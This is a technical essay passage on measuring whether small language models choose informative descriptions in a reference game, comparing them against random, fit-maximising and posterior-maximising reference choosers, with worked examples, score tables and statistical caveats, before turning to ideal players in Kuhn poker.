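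Suppose the objects in view are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker wants to pick out the blue circle with one word. The literal listener would give the blue circle a probability of one half after hearing "blue", which is true of two objects, and 1 after hearing "circle", which is true of only one. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) works through this case and finds that the speaker should say "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. Frank and Goodman asked 206 people to bet on which word a speaker would use in displays like this one, and the average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98.

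The RSA speaker sometimes says "blue" because a parameter, $\alpha$, sets how strictly the speaker pursues the goal. With constant word costs, the speaker's preference for a word is proportional to the literal listener's probability raised to the power $\alpha$, and the example uses $\alpha = 1$. As $\alpha$ grows, the speaker chooses the best word more consistently and approaches a posterior-maximising chooser. Raising positive numbers to the same positive power never changes their order, so Huynh can identify the best option without choosing a value of $\alpha$.

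In Frank and Goodman's games, a word is either true or false of an object. Both "blue" and "circle" are true of the blue circle, so a fit-maximising chooser would rate them equally, and the speaker can choose the more informative word without losing accuracy. Huynh's fits are graded, so the more informative description can be less accurate.

### A worked example

A smaller example task has three options and four equally likely pairs, one of which is the target. Option A fits the target perfectly but fits the distractors nearly as well. Option B fits the target less well and hardly fits the distractors. Option C fits one of the distractors.

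| Option | Fit to target | Fit to the distractors | Summed fit | Posterior | Fit score | Posterior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.294 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.050 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random chooser, expected | | | | | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The posteriors are $1.0/3.4 = 0.294$ for A, $0.6/1.0 = 0.60$ for B and $0.1/2.0 = 0.05$ for C. The fit-maximising chooser sends A and the posterior-maximising chooser sends B. If the listener hears nothing, the target's probability is 0.25, so A raises it only slightly and B more than doubles it.

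The last two columns rescale these numbers, because raw fits and posteriors are hard to compare across items. On one item, the best available option might give the target a probability of 0.3, and on another 0.03. Huynh sets the worst option on each item to 0 and the best to 1. If $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest fits to the target on the menu, and $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest posteriors, the two scores are

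$$\text{fit score}(o) = \frac{f(o, h^*) - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

$$\text{posterior score}(o) = \frac{P(h^* \mid o) - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}.$$

For option B, the fit score is $(0.6 - 0.1)/(1.0 - 0.1) = 0.56$. For option A, the posterior score is $(0.294 - 0.05)/(0.60 - 0.05) = 0.44$.

The second formula corrects the one printed in Huynh's paper, which subtracts the minimum fit in the numerator instead of the minimum posterior. In this example, the printed formula would give B, the best option, a score of 0.91 instead of 1, and C, the worst, −0.09 instead of 0. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because Huynh reports a posterior score of exactly 1.000 for the posterior-maximising chooser, which matches the corrected formula.

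The random chooser picks each option equally often, so its expected score is the average over the menu and doesn't require simulation. Here that average is $(1 + 0.56 + 0)/3 \approx 0.52$ for fit and $(0.44 + 1 + 0)/3 \approx 0.48$ for the posterior. Because the average depends on the menu, Huynh calculates it separately for every item. If one option were excellent and five were nearly useless, for example, the expected score would be not much more than one in six.

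In this example, the fit-maximising chooser helps the listener slightly less than the random chooser, with a posterior score of 0.44 against 0.48. An accurate description can be a poor choice when it fits everything else just as well. The posterior-maximising chooser has a fit score of 0.56, barely above the random chooser's 0.52. An evaluator who looked only at fit might conclude that it was choosing at random, although it is the only one of the three that does the task well. The evaluator needs both scores to distinguish the three choosers.

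Rescaling also discards the original size of the probabilities. If the target has a probability of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 under three options, their posterior scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, although the listener's chance of guessing right barely changes. A score of 1 means no option on the menu was better, but the listener may still be very likely to guess wrong.

A chooser can have the same average score as the random chooser without picking at random. One that always takes the best option on half of the items and the worst on the other half also averages 0.5, and it may be perfectly consistent.

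### Conflict items and ties

In Huynh's example item, the target is a grapefruit and a faucet. "About the size of a football" describes this pair best, with a fit of 1.00, so both objects lie inside the football interval. But that interval is the most crowded of the six, with 468 of the 1,118 objects in the pool, while the interval for "about the size of a chicken egg" contains 231. The egg description has a fit of only 0.58, but it gives the listener a higher probability of the target, so the posterior-maximising chooser sends it.

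The difference between the two descriptions is larger than those counts suggest, because a pair has a fit of 1 only if both of its objects lie inside the interval. If the lists were random draws from the pool, about 18 of the 100 pairs would fit the football description perfectly, and only about four would fit the egg description. Near misses add to both totals. The egg wins on this item only if the summed fit of the football description is more than about 1.7 times that of the egg description, since $1.00/0.58 \approx 1.7$.

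Items on which the two maximising choosers pick different options are conflict items, and Huynh's main analysis uses 125 of them. On other items, a chooser that sends the shared favourite might be following either rule. Huynh measures how far the rules pull apart by the fit that a chooser gives up by discriminating:

$$\text{fit cost} = f(o_{\text{fit}}, h^*) - f(o_{\text{post}}, h^*).$$

The loss of fit to the target is $1.00 - 0.58 = 0.42$ for the grapefruit and the faucet, and 0.4 in the worked example. This loss doesn't determine how much the listener gains. In the worked example, the listener's probability rises by about 0.31 if the chooser sends B instead of A. If A had fitted all the distractors perfectly, the listener's probability after A would have been 0.25 and the gain 0.35, with the same loss of fit.

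When the cost is close to zero, the posterior-maximising and fit-maximising choosers send descriptions that suit the target almost equally well, so their fit scores can't distinguish them. Huynh sorted the conflict items into tenths by cost. In the lowest tenth, the posterior-maximising chooser's average fit score is 0.972, against 1 for the fit-maximising chooser. In the highest tenth, the posterior-maximising chooser averages only 0.403, even though it does the task perfectly. That is about the same as the random chooser's average of 0.399 over all the conflict items.

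The posterior scores are further apart. On the conflict items, the random chooser averages 0.459, the fit-maximising chooser 0.691 and the posterior-maximising chooser 1 by definition. So accurate description usually helps Huynh's listener more than random choice does, unlike in the worked example, but much less than the best available choice does.

The posterior-maximising rule doesn't always name a single option. Suppose every object on both lists is smaller than a taxi. Each of them is then further from the aircraft-carrier interval than from the taxi interval by the same distance, $c$, so

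$$f(\text{carrier}, h) = e^{-c/w} \times f(\text{taxi}, h)$$

for every pair. The constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the posterior, and it cancels. If "taxi" has a fit of 0.2 to the target and a summed fit of 0.8, and the constant is one half, then "aircraft carrier" has fits of 0.1 and 0.4, and both give a posterior of 0.25. A listener who hears either description should conclude that the pair is one of the larger ones, and to exactly the same degree.

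In 84.7% of the ties, all the objects lie outside both intervals. Huynh averages the scores of tied options, so the order in which the program lists them makes no difference. Averaging matters for the fit score because "taxi" and "aircraft carrier" are equally informative here but not equally accurate. The calculation also identifies the ties that an evaluator needs to know about to judge consistency fairly.

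### Are these the right references?

Reference choosers are useful only if the evaluator can compute them independently of the model under test. Huynh's fits meet this condition because they depend on human ratings and a fixed formula. A model's own probabilities would not be a safe substitute, because they are the probabilities that the model, as a speaker, sends each description when it knows the target. To convert them into a listener's beliefs with Bayes' theorem, the evaluator would have to assume that the model already chooses rationally, which is what the test is supposed to check.

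Independence doesn't make the ratings correct. Stoinski and colleagues report that averages from two random halves of their ratings had a mean correlation of 0.97 across the properties they measured, which is again a measure of reliability. To check validity, they compared their ratings with other published ones and found a mean correlation of 0.85. They also didn't tell the workers whether size meant length, height or volume. A hula hoop is wide but contains very little plastic, so a model could disagree with its rating without misunderstanding the task.

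The exponential curve is a further assumption. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) studied how people extend the names they invent for tangrams, abstract figures built from simple shapes, to other tangrams that look similar. A quadratic curve fitted the results better than an exponential one, perhaps because it is unclear what tangrams depict. The sizes of everyday objects are less ambiguous, so the exponential is still a reasonable choice for them, though it may not be the right one.

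The choice of curve affects the chooser that maximises the posterior but not the one that maximises fit. The best-fitting option is the one whose interval is nearest to the target's worse-described object, and this is true for any curve that falls steadily with distance. The posterior also depends on the sum of many partial fits to the distractors, which changes with the curve. A different curve would generally break the exact tie between the taxi and the aircraft carrier, for example. Huynh considers the uncertainty from the choice of curve as large as that from the choice between three ways of reading off a model's preferred option, which agree only about 60% of the time. The posterior-maximising chooser is exact given its assumptions, but other reasonable assumptions would change some of its picks.

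A reference also has to match the intended task. Huynh's instructions are to help another person work out which pair it is, so maximising the listener's probability of the right pair is closer to that task than maximising accuracy. But people usually expect a helpful speaker to be truthful as well. In RSA models, speakers only say things that are literally true, as *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* points out. Huynh's formula has no such restriction. On the grapefruit item, the posterior-maximising chooser passes over a description that is true of both objects and sends one that is not true of both. A person who refused to call a faucet egg-sized might have fully understood the task.

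The most debatable assumption is that the listener is literal. Huynh's listener weighs every pair by how well the description fits it, without accounting for why the chooser sent that description instead of another. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) sets out the usual hierarchy. Above the literal listener is a speaker who chooses words for that listener, then a listener who reasons about that speaker, then a speaker who chooses words for that second listener, and so on. The posterior-maximising chooser is the first speaker in this hierarchy.

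Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, used a game in which higher rungs make a difference. The speaker wants to pick out a green monster with a red hat from a set that also contains a robot with a red hat and a green monster with a blue hat. The speaker can name a monster or a hat, but there is no message for "robot". "Green monster" and "red hat" are each true of two figures, so a literal listener would give the right one a probability of one half after either message. A more sophisticated listener would notice that a speaker who meant the robot could only have said "red hat". If this listener assumes that speakers choose at random among the true messages, they give the right figure a probability of one third after "red hat" and one half after "green monster". A speaker who expects such a listener should therefore prefer "green monster", although the two messages are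 equally good under the literal-listener rule.

In the worked example, the right choice can change with the kind of chooser the listener expects. Suppose the listener has learned that the chooser always sends the best-fitting option. Of the four pairs, A best describes the target and two of the distractors, and C best describes the third distractor. A listener who hears A therefore gives the target a probability of one third. The listener never expects B and has no rule for interpreting it, so a chooser who knows this has a good reason to send A. If the listener instead expects a posterior-maximising chooser, B is even better than the formula implies, because that chooser would send B only for the target.

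Experiments with people partly support the literal-listener rule as a model of how speakers choose messages. When Franke and Degen ran the monster game, speakers chose "green monster" 53% of the time and "red hat" 45%, close to an even split. In an easier game, where one true message was clearly more informative to a literal listener than the other, speakers chose it 82% of the time. From all the speakers' choices, Franke and Degen estimated that about 84% of people choose messages as if for a literal listener, 12% pick any true message, and 4% reason a step further.

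Listeners varied more. Franke and Degen estimated that only about 30% interpreted messages literally, and that the rest drew some inference from what the speaker could have said instead. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) found less reasoning of this kind. In its three experiments, a literal-listener model that also accounted for the salience of objects predicted people's interpretations as well as the RSA model did. Each participant saw only one display. Franke and Degen's participants saw 66 and played the speaker first, which may have encouraged them to consider what else the speaker could have said. Huynh's task describes the listener only as another person, with no shared history, so the literal listener is a defensible default.

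*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects to this starting point for ordinary conversation. It argues that a speaker who plans for a purely literal listener is naive, and that such planning suits only a language with nothing beyond literal meaning. Choosing one message from a fixed menu is closer to using such a language than most conversations are, but the listener can still wonder why the chooser didn't choose the other five descriptions.

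Huynh accepts that a model or person who reasons about how the listener will interpret the choice may reasonably depart from the posterior-maximising option, and limits the claim about distance from that option to the literal-listener account. The fit score is less open to this objection because it involves no listener. A chooser with a low posterior score but a high fit score may be describing the target truthfully or choosing for a listener who expects accuracy. If it does no better than the random chooser on either score, neither explanation works, and its defender would have to name another convention that makes its choices useful to a listener.

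## What the reference choosers showed about seven language models

Huynh scored seven small language models against the three reference choosers. By the chance-corrected measure, every model's choices seemed to depend on the item. But none of the models came close to the posterior-maximising chooser, and for some, the results on 125 items did not show that their choices helped the listener more than random picks would.

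### The models and the items

Four of the models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They share a training recipe, so differences between them should mostly reflect size. Two more are the base versions of the 1.7B and 8B models. They can continue a text but haven't been trained to follow instructions. The seventh, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI, shows whether a result is specific to the Qwen family.

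The main analysis uses the 125 conflict items about size. Huynh gave each model every item twice, with the six descriptions in a different random order each time. A program read the probability that the model gave to each description as the next piece of text and recorded the most probable one as the model's choice, so the models didn't write answers themselves.

This procedure involves no random draw. In *Robust Is Salient*, a follow-up with the same models and items, Huynh (2026) reran all 3,500 prompts about size, and every choice stayed the same. Repeated trials in this study would therefore have given every model a perfect score, so only the change of order tests the models.

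The follow-up also corrects the listener's formula printed in the first paper. Before computing the posterior, the program that built the items divided each fit by the summed fit of all the options to the same pair:

$$P(h^* \mid o) = \frac{w(o, h^*)}{\sum_h w(o, h)}, \qquad w(o, h) = \frac{f(o, h)}{\sum_{o'} f(o', h)}.$$

This listener assumes a sender who picks descriptions in proportion to their fit, so it is a little less literal than the printed formula implies. In the worked example with options A, B and C, the posteriors become 0.27, 0.59 and 0.05 instead of 0.29, 0.60 and 0.05. Neither maximising chooser changes its pick here, but the best option could change on an item with closer posteriors.

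### Three ways to read off a choice

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole description is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. The simplest of Huynh's three scoring rules, the unnormalised sum, picks the description with the highest total:

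$$\text{sum}(o) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(t_j \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}).$$

This rule favours short descriptions, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. On the menu about movement, "moves" takes one token and "stays still" takes three, so "moves" has an advantage unrelated to the objects.

The per-token mean divides the sum by $n$. It can over-correct, because the later tokens of a phrase are often easy to predict. After "aircraft", the word "carrier" barely lowers the description's sum and raises its average. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports this problem in a grammar test. After the early stages of training, a two-token verb form always had a higher average than the competing one-token form.

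The third rule, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares two prompts:

$$\text{PMI}(o) = \log P(o \mid \text{prompt}) - \log P(o \mid \text{neutral prompt}).$$

The neutral prompt shows the same menu in the same order but leaves out the objects, so PMI measures how much the objects raised the probability of the description. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) proposed a version of this score for multiple-choice questions because an answer's raw probability depends partly on its wording. Huynh chose PMI as the main rule in advance and recomputed the main findings under the other two rules.

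The rules can disagree completely, as these invented figures for three descriptions show. (The average per token is the geometric mean, which ranks the descriptions in the same order as the mean of the logarithms.)

| Description | Tokens | Probability with the objects | Probability without them | Average per token | Ratio of the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
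| Y | 3 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.7 |
| Z | 2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 3.0 |

The sum picks X and the per-token mean picks Y. PMI picks Z because the objects tripled Z's probability. PMI can therefore select a description that the model would rarely produce.

Huynh gives two rates of agreement between the rules on the chosen option, 58.0% and 63.4%, presumably for PMI against each of the others. Both are well above the one in six expected from unrelated choices, but around two choices in five still depend on the rule, so it is hard to say what the model chose in those cases.

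Other evaluations have the same difficulty. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) trained six Norwegian models on different collections of text and ranked them with two reasonable evaluation setups. The setups differed in how they normalised probabilities and in several other respects, and the two rankings were largely the reverse of each other (Kendall's $\tau = -0.6$, where −1 is a complete reversal).

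### The scores

Seven models and three rules give 21 combinations, which Huynh calls cells. The table shows the average posterior score and the excess for each cell. A dagger marks a posterior score that Huynh could not distinguish from the random chooser's.

| Chooser | PMI: posterior score | PMI: excess | Sum: posterior score | Sum: excess | Mean: posterior score | Mean: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
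| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.498† | 0.048 | 0.555 | 0.130 | 0.543 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.543 | 0.080 | 0.577 | 0.059 | 0.564 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.561 | 0.090 | 0.598 | 0.223 | 0.609 | 0.182 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.670 | 0.260 | 0.654 | 0.143 | 0.655 | 0.221 |
| Qwen3-1.7B base | 0.463† | 0.097 | 0.482† | 0.133 | 0.505† | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 0.503† | 0.154 | 0.481† | 0.216 | 0.493† | 0.182 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.472† | 0.146 | 0.598 | 0.048 | 0.601 | 0.069 |
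| Random chooser | 0.459 | 0 | 0.459 | 0 | 0.459 | 0 |
| Fit-maximising chooser | 0.691 | | 0.691 | | 0.691 | |
| Posterior-maximising chooser | 1.000 | | 1.000 | | 1.000 | |

The posterior scores run from 0.463 to 0.670, all below the fit-maximising chooser's 0.691. The highest, for the instruction-trained 8B model under PMI, is only about 39% of the way from the random chooser's score to the posterior-maximising chooser's. Yet the excess is positive in all 21 cells, from 0.024 to 0.260, so an evaluator who had only the excess figures might conclude that all seven models were doing the task, some better than others.

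The base version of the 8B model shows the gap most clearly. Under the unnormalised sum, its excess of 0.216 is the fourth highest of the 21 (Huynh ranks it third in the text), but its posterior score is only 0.022 above random. Under the same sum, Qwen3-1.7B has an excess of 0.059 and a posterior score 0.118 above random. An evaluator who chose between the two by excess would pick the one that helps the listener less.

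A similar reversal occurs within one model, OLMo. When the rule changes from PMI to the sum, OLMo's excess falls from 0.146 to 0.048 while its posterior score rises from 0.472 to 0.598. The model and the prompts are the same under both rules, so the excess can't be a fixed property of the model that measures how well it does the task.

The instruction-trained 8B model has a median posterior score between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the rule, so it scores above its average on a typical item and its largest losses are on a minority of items. None of the other models has a median above 0.71. In every cell, the model picks the best-fitting option in both orders on fewer than half of the items, so no model simply chooses the best fit with occasional errors.

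Scores on fit are worse still for some models. The random chooser averages 0.399, and five cells are below it:

- the 8B base model, with 0.231 under the sum and 0.179 under the per-token mean
- the 1.7B base model, with 0.225 under the per-token mean
- OLMo, with 0.239 under PMI
- Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.389 under PMI.

Huynh counts all five as worse than random at describing the target. The first four differences are all at least 0.16, which is too large to be chance, because an average of 125 scores between 0 and 1 has a 95% margin of error of at most about 0.09. The fifth difference is only 0.01 and could easily be chance.

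### What might the models be responding to?

If the models' choices depend on the objects but don't serve the listener, the models must be following something else, possibly a different but sensible convention. For example, a cautious sender might worry that a third person will argue for a wrong pair, and choose a description that makes a wrong pair hard to argue for. In the follow-up, Huynh calculated the best description against such an opponent. On all 108 size items where a persuasive enough opponent changes the best choice, the safest description was the one with the highest fit. A very cautious sender would therefore behave like the fit-maximising chooser on these items, but no model in the table matches that chooser's score.

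Another test measures how the fit score changes as an item's fit cost rises. The posterior-maximising chooser's score falls with a slope of about −0.90, while the fit-maximising chooser's score stays at 1. The models' slopes run from −0.43 to +0.25. Only three of the 21 slopes have an interval that excludes zero, and these all belong to one model and change sign between rules. There is no clear sign that the models weigh accuracy against discrimination.

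Huynh rules out a general preference for certain descriptions and a tendency to pick certain positions, because neither would produce a positive excess here. Huynh leaves the question open otherwise and thinks an answer would need new items. Some possible explanations may be easier to test. For example, the existing size ratings could be used to score a chooser that reads only one of the two objects and to count how often each model makes the same choice.

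Adding a sentence to the prompt to state that the other person will consider every possible pairing also changed some choices, although the original prompt already implies this. Over all four object properties, the three smaller instruction-trained Qwen models kept their choice 89% to 93% of the time, but the 8B model did so only 62% of the time. On the 108 size items in the follow-up, the added sentence changed between 14% and 37% of choices, depending on the model.

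The model that did best on the task was also the least stable under this rewording. This is only one model, and it would be reasonable for a chooser that had overlooked the other pairs to change its choice. But an evaluator who used rewording as the only test would have ranked this model last of the four.

### Simpler choosers did better

Huynh also scored choosers that don't prompt a language model. One uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, to measure how similar the objects and descriptions are in meaning. It doesn't take the listener into account, but its posterior score is 0.640. Huynh reports that this beats 15 of the 21 cells. By the averages in the table it beats 18, since only the three cells of the instruction-trained 8B model are higher.

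Another similarity measure, based on a database of the words that people associate with each other, scored 0.593. One based on ConceptNet, a network of common-sense facts, scored 0.651, but that figure covers only 55 items, so it isn't directly comparable with the rest.

Huynh then added a pragmatic layer to these two measures. As in the rational speech acts model, the layer treats the similarities as a literal listener's judgements and picks the description with the highest posterior. The word-association chooser fell from 0.593 to 0.510 and the ConceptNet chooser from 0.651 to 0.472, which Huynh could not distinguish from random. The layer should have brought both choosers closer to the posterior-maximising one.

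A likely reason is that the layer needs good similarities for all 100 pairs, whereas a literal chooser needs them only for the target. Errors about the distractors enter the sum in the posterior and can make a poor description look distinctive. The drop for ConceptNet is hard to interpret because the version with the layer covers 116 items. But the word-association result suggests that applying the right formula to poor estimates can give worse choices than ignoring the listener.

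### When the answer is a letter

In the results so far, the model answered by repeating the text of a description. Huynh had also planned a version in which the options are lettered and the model answers with a letter, and predicted that the two formats would largely agree, but they didn't. With letters, permutation consistency was at or below chance in all 32 combinations of model, object property and label style, and in eleven of them the model picked the same letter every time. Labels written as "(A)" and as a bare "A" led to the same option only 64.9% of the time.

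The program shuffles the options, so the evaluator learns nothing about the objects from letters that a model picks out of habit. Huynh therefore dropped the format from the main analysis and reported it as a failed prediction.

Earlier work had found a milder form of the same bias. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traced much of it to the option letters. Removing the letters and asking for the answer's content noticeably reduced the bias, while shuffling the letters among the options hardly changed it.

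Larger models may not fail like this. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to every question of a general-knowledge test at A, then at B, and so on. When models answered directly, accuracy varied by 15.3 percentage points between positions for Qwen3-1.7B, 6.6 for Qwen3-8B and 3.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When Qwen3-1.7B was told to think step by step, its variation fell to 5.1 points. Accuracy hardly varied for models that reason at length before answering.

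Qwen3-8B can evidently use letters on questions it can answer. On Huynh's items, a model may favor one description only faintly, and a slight bias toward one letter could then determine its choice. Qian and colleagues also found that lettered options become more useful as models get larger, and that small models give a clearer signal when the evaluator scores the answer texts.

Size was the only one of four object properties on which the models showed item-sensitivity throughout, even with full descriptions as answers. On the other three, which Huynh labels "manmade", "moves" and "hold", the models were too inconsistent to test whether a model can be consistent without being competent. Under PMI, the excess for "moves" was negative for all four instruction-trained Qwen models.

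Huynh chose size as the main property based on this result. Choosing the property with the clearest excess makes the excess look somewhat larger than it would on new items, but this could hardly explain values above 0.2.

### How precise are these figures?

Huynh prints no intervals for the excess, so it isn't obvious that the smallest one, 0.024, differs from zero. A rough margin can be calculated for a chooser that ignores the items and picks option $i$ with probability $q_i$. Over $n$ items with two trials each, the standard error of its excess is about

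$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i q_i^2 + \left(\sum_i q_i^2\right)^2 - 2\sum_i q_i^3}{n}}.$$

With 125 items and six equally popular options, the standard error is 0.033, so chance alone could produce an excess anywhere between about −0.065 and +0.065. The excess of 0.024 is well inside that range. It would be convincing only if the model had given almost nine tenths of its answers to a single option, because the standard error would then be much smaller.

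The data therefore don't fully support the claim that every model is item-sensitive under every rule. But in 15 of the 21 cells, the excess is larger than even the widest margin, which is about 0.088 and applies to a chooser that splits its answers evenly between two options. Those 15 include six of the eight cells with a dagger, including all three for the 8B base model.

Huynh does give bootstrap intervals for the posterior scores. A program draws 125 items at random from the original 125, allowing repeats, and averages the difference between the model and the random chooser. It does this 4,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. The two orders of an item stay together because two answers to the same item aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason. Huynh also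 compares the model and the random chooser item by item, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for comparing two models.

The intervals extend about 0.06 on either side of the estimates. For the 8B base model under the sum, the difference of 0.022 could therefore be from about −0.04 to +0.08. At the top of that range, the model would be a third of the way from the random chooser to the fit-maximising one. Huynh calls such cells "not distinguishable from random" rather than equal to it.

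To show that a model is practically equal to the random chooser, an evaluator would have to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, then show that the interval for the measured difference lies entirely within those bounds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such bounds. If the bound were 0.05, which Huynh had chosen as the smallest effect of interest for a related analysis, no cell with a margin of 0.06 could pass, even if its measured difference were exactly zero.

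Margins shrink with the square root of the number of items, so reducing them from 0.06 to 0.02 would take $(0.06/0.02)^2 = 9$ times as many conflict items, or 1,125. If the averages stayed the same, six of the eight cells would then be distinguishable from random, some only barely. Huynh's count of eight therefore depends on the number of items in the study as well as on the models' behavior.

Finding more items shouldn't be difficult. Huynh drew the items from a pool of 200,000 candidates, 18.7% of which are conflict items, although these are spread over the four properties. The gain might be smaller than the square-root rule implies, since the pool reuses the same 1,118 objects. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with 100 mathematics problems. A model's score had a standard deviation between draws of 2.7 percentage points when the problems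 came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten.

More items about size also can't reduce the uncertainty about other properties. In another of Qiu's tests, all the programming tasks in an evaluation came from a single code repository, so resampling whole repositories gave no usable interval. Similarly, Huynh's intervals apply to new items about size, but an interval for menus in general would need several menus on which the models respond to the items.

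Even the existing intervals may be slightly narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, are too small for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. Huynh used a bootstrap instead, but with 125 items its intervals shouldn't be trusted to the second decimal place.

Huynh also applies a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons. With 21 comparisons at the usual 5% level, about one would show a difference by chance even if all the models chose at random. The correction requires stronger evidence for each comparison, and the number of cells that can't be distinguished from random rises from eight to eleven. This increase isn't further evidence that the models choose at random, because a stricter test would tend to raise the count whether or not the differences are real.

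### Consistent models that don't do the task

The 8B base model's posterior scores are close to random, but its excess of 0.154 to 0.216 means it isn't choosing at random. Its fit scores under two of the rules are also far below random. It must be following some pattern that leads it to inaccurate descriptions, which happen to help the listener about as much as random ones.

The two corrections for chance also differ, because the excess allows for how often a model picks each option overall, while the random chooser used for the posterior score picks all six equally often. If some descriptions are informative on most items, a model could beat this random chooser by picking them often, even if its choices don't depend on the objects. A model whose choices do depend on the objects could also score about the same as the random chooser because the descriptions it picks most often are usually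 poor. To separate these effects, an evaluator could shuffle the model's own choices among the items and measure how much its score drops.

But the main argument doesn't depend on any model being random. For the 8B base model under the sum, the upper end of the interval for the posterior score is about 0.54, far below both 0.691 and 1. The model's excess of 0.216 is more than twice the largest margin of error. This is enough to show that a real model can respond to the items fairly reliably and still do the intended task badly.

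### How often does this happen?

Across the 21 cells, Huynh finds a correlation of 0.30 between the excess and the distance from the random chooser, and concludes that item-sensitivity is a very weak indicator of whether a model is responding to anything the experiment is about. Recomputed from the table for each rule separately, the correlation is about 0.65 under PMI, −0.26 under the sum and 0.46 under the per-token mean. More consistent models therefore do noticeably better or slightly worse, depending on the rule.

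With seven models for each rule, none of these figures is reliable. Removing the instruction-trained 8B model, for instance, changes the correlation under PMI from 0.65 to about −0.32. The 21 cells also aren't independent, because each model appears three times with the same items. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about −0.15 to 0.65 around the correlation of 0.30. If the three rules together provide no more information than one measurement per model, the interval widens to about −0.59 to 0.86, which includes both moderate negative and strong positive correlations.

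Noise in the excess also pulls the correlation towards zero, as does the lack of any model that does the task well. Adding the posterior-maximising chooser to the table as a 22nd cell, with an excess of, say, 0.70, would raise the correlation to about 0.82. So even if the correlation is low among weak models, consistency might still distinguish a good model from a bad one.

Six of the eight cells that look random belong to the two base models, which few evaluators would use as judges. Huynh also prompted these models in the chat format of their instruction-trained versions, which may not have appeared in their training data. Only two of the 15 cells for instruction-trained models look random, both under PMI. All five of these models beat the random chooser under the other two rules.

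Results can also differ for other systems. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) compared AI agents on programming tasks and found that, for most of them, consistency and success rose together. But two agents that solved similar shares of the tasks differed more than tenfold in consistency. The study's consistency measure also builds on features of behaviour that predict success, so some of the link between consistency and success may come from how the measure was constructed.

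Huynh's models are also a narrow sample. The largest is about thirteen times the size of the smallest. DeepSeek-V4, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, is 200 times larger than Huynh's largest. None of the seven could reason in writing before choosing, although doing so might help with a task of comparing 100 pairs. The study is a preprint by one researcher, and nobody seems to have repeated it independently.

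Neither Huynh nor the follow-up has data from people, though Huynh has designed and piloted a version of the test for them. If people scored close to 1, the models' results would show a clear lack of competence. If people also scored around 0.6, the likelier explanation would be that the posterior-maximising chooser poorly describes what the instructions ask for, or that choosing well from this menu is very hard.

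## Random and ideal players as references in card games and consumer choice

Huynh's posterior-maximising chooser depends on human size ratings and on an assumption about the listener, so a low score could be partly due to a poor reference. In a small card game, the rules fix every payoff, and a program can calculate how an ideal player would play. Economists who study shopping have no such ideal, because nobody can calculate what a person ought to like. They mostly compare people with simulated shoppers who choose at random.

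### What an ideal player would believe

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three language models (Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo) play five two-player games with hidden information. The simplest game is Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The first player can bet another chip or check (decline to bet). After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet must call by adding a chip, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

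An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better on average by changing only their own strategy. In the Kuhn poker equilibrium, after a check, the second player always bets with a king, never bets with a queen, and bluffs with a jack one time in three.

Suppose the first player holds the queen, checks, and then faces a bet. Before the bet, the opponent was equally likely to hold the jack or the king. Bayes' theorem now gives

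$$P(\text{king} \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

This is the equilibrium posterior, the belief a player should hold about the hidden card if the opponent follows the equilibrium. A best response to a belief is any move with the highest expected payoff under that belief. If the player thinks the opponent has the king with probability $b$, calling wins or loses two chips, for an average of $2(1-b) - 2b = 2 - 4b$. Folding loses the one chip already in the pot. So calling is the best response if $b$ is below 3/4, folding is the best response if $b$ is above 3/4, and both are best responses if $b$ is exactly 3/4.

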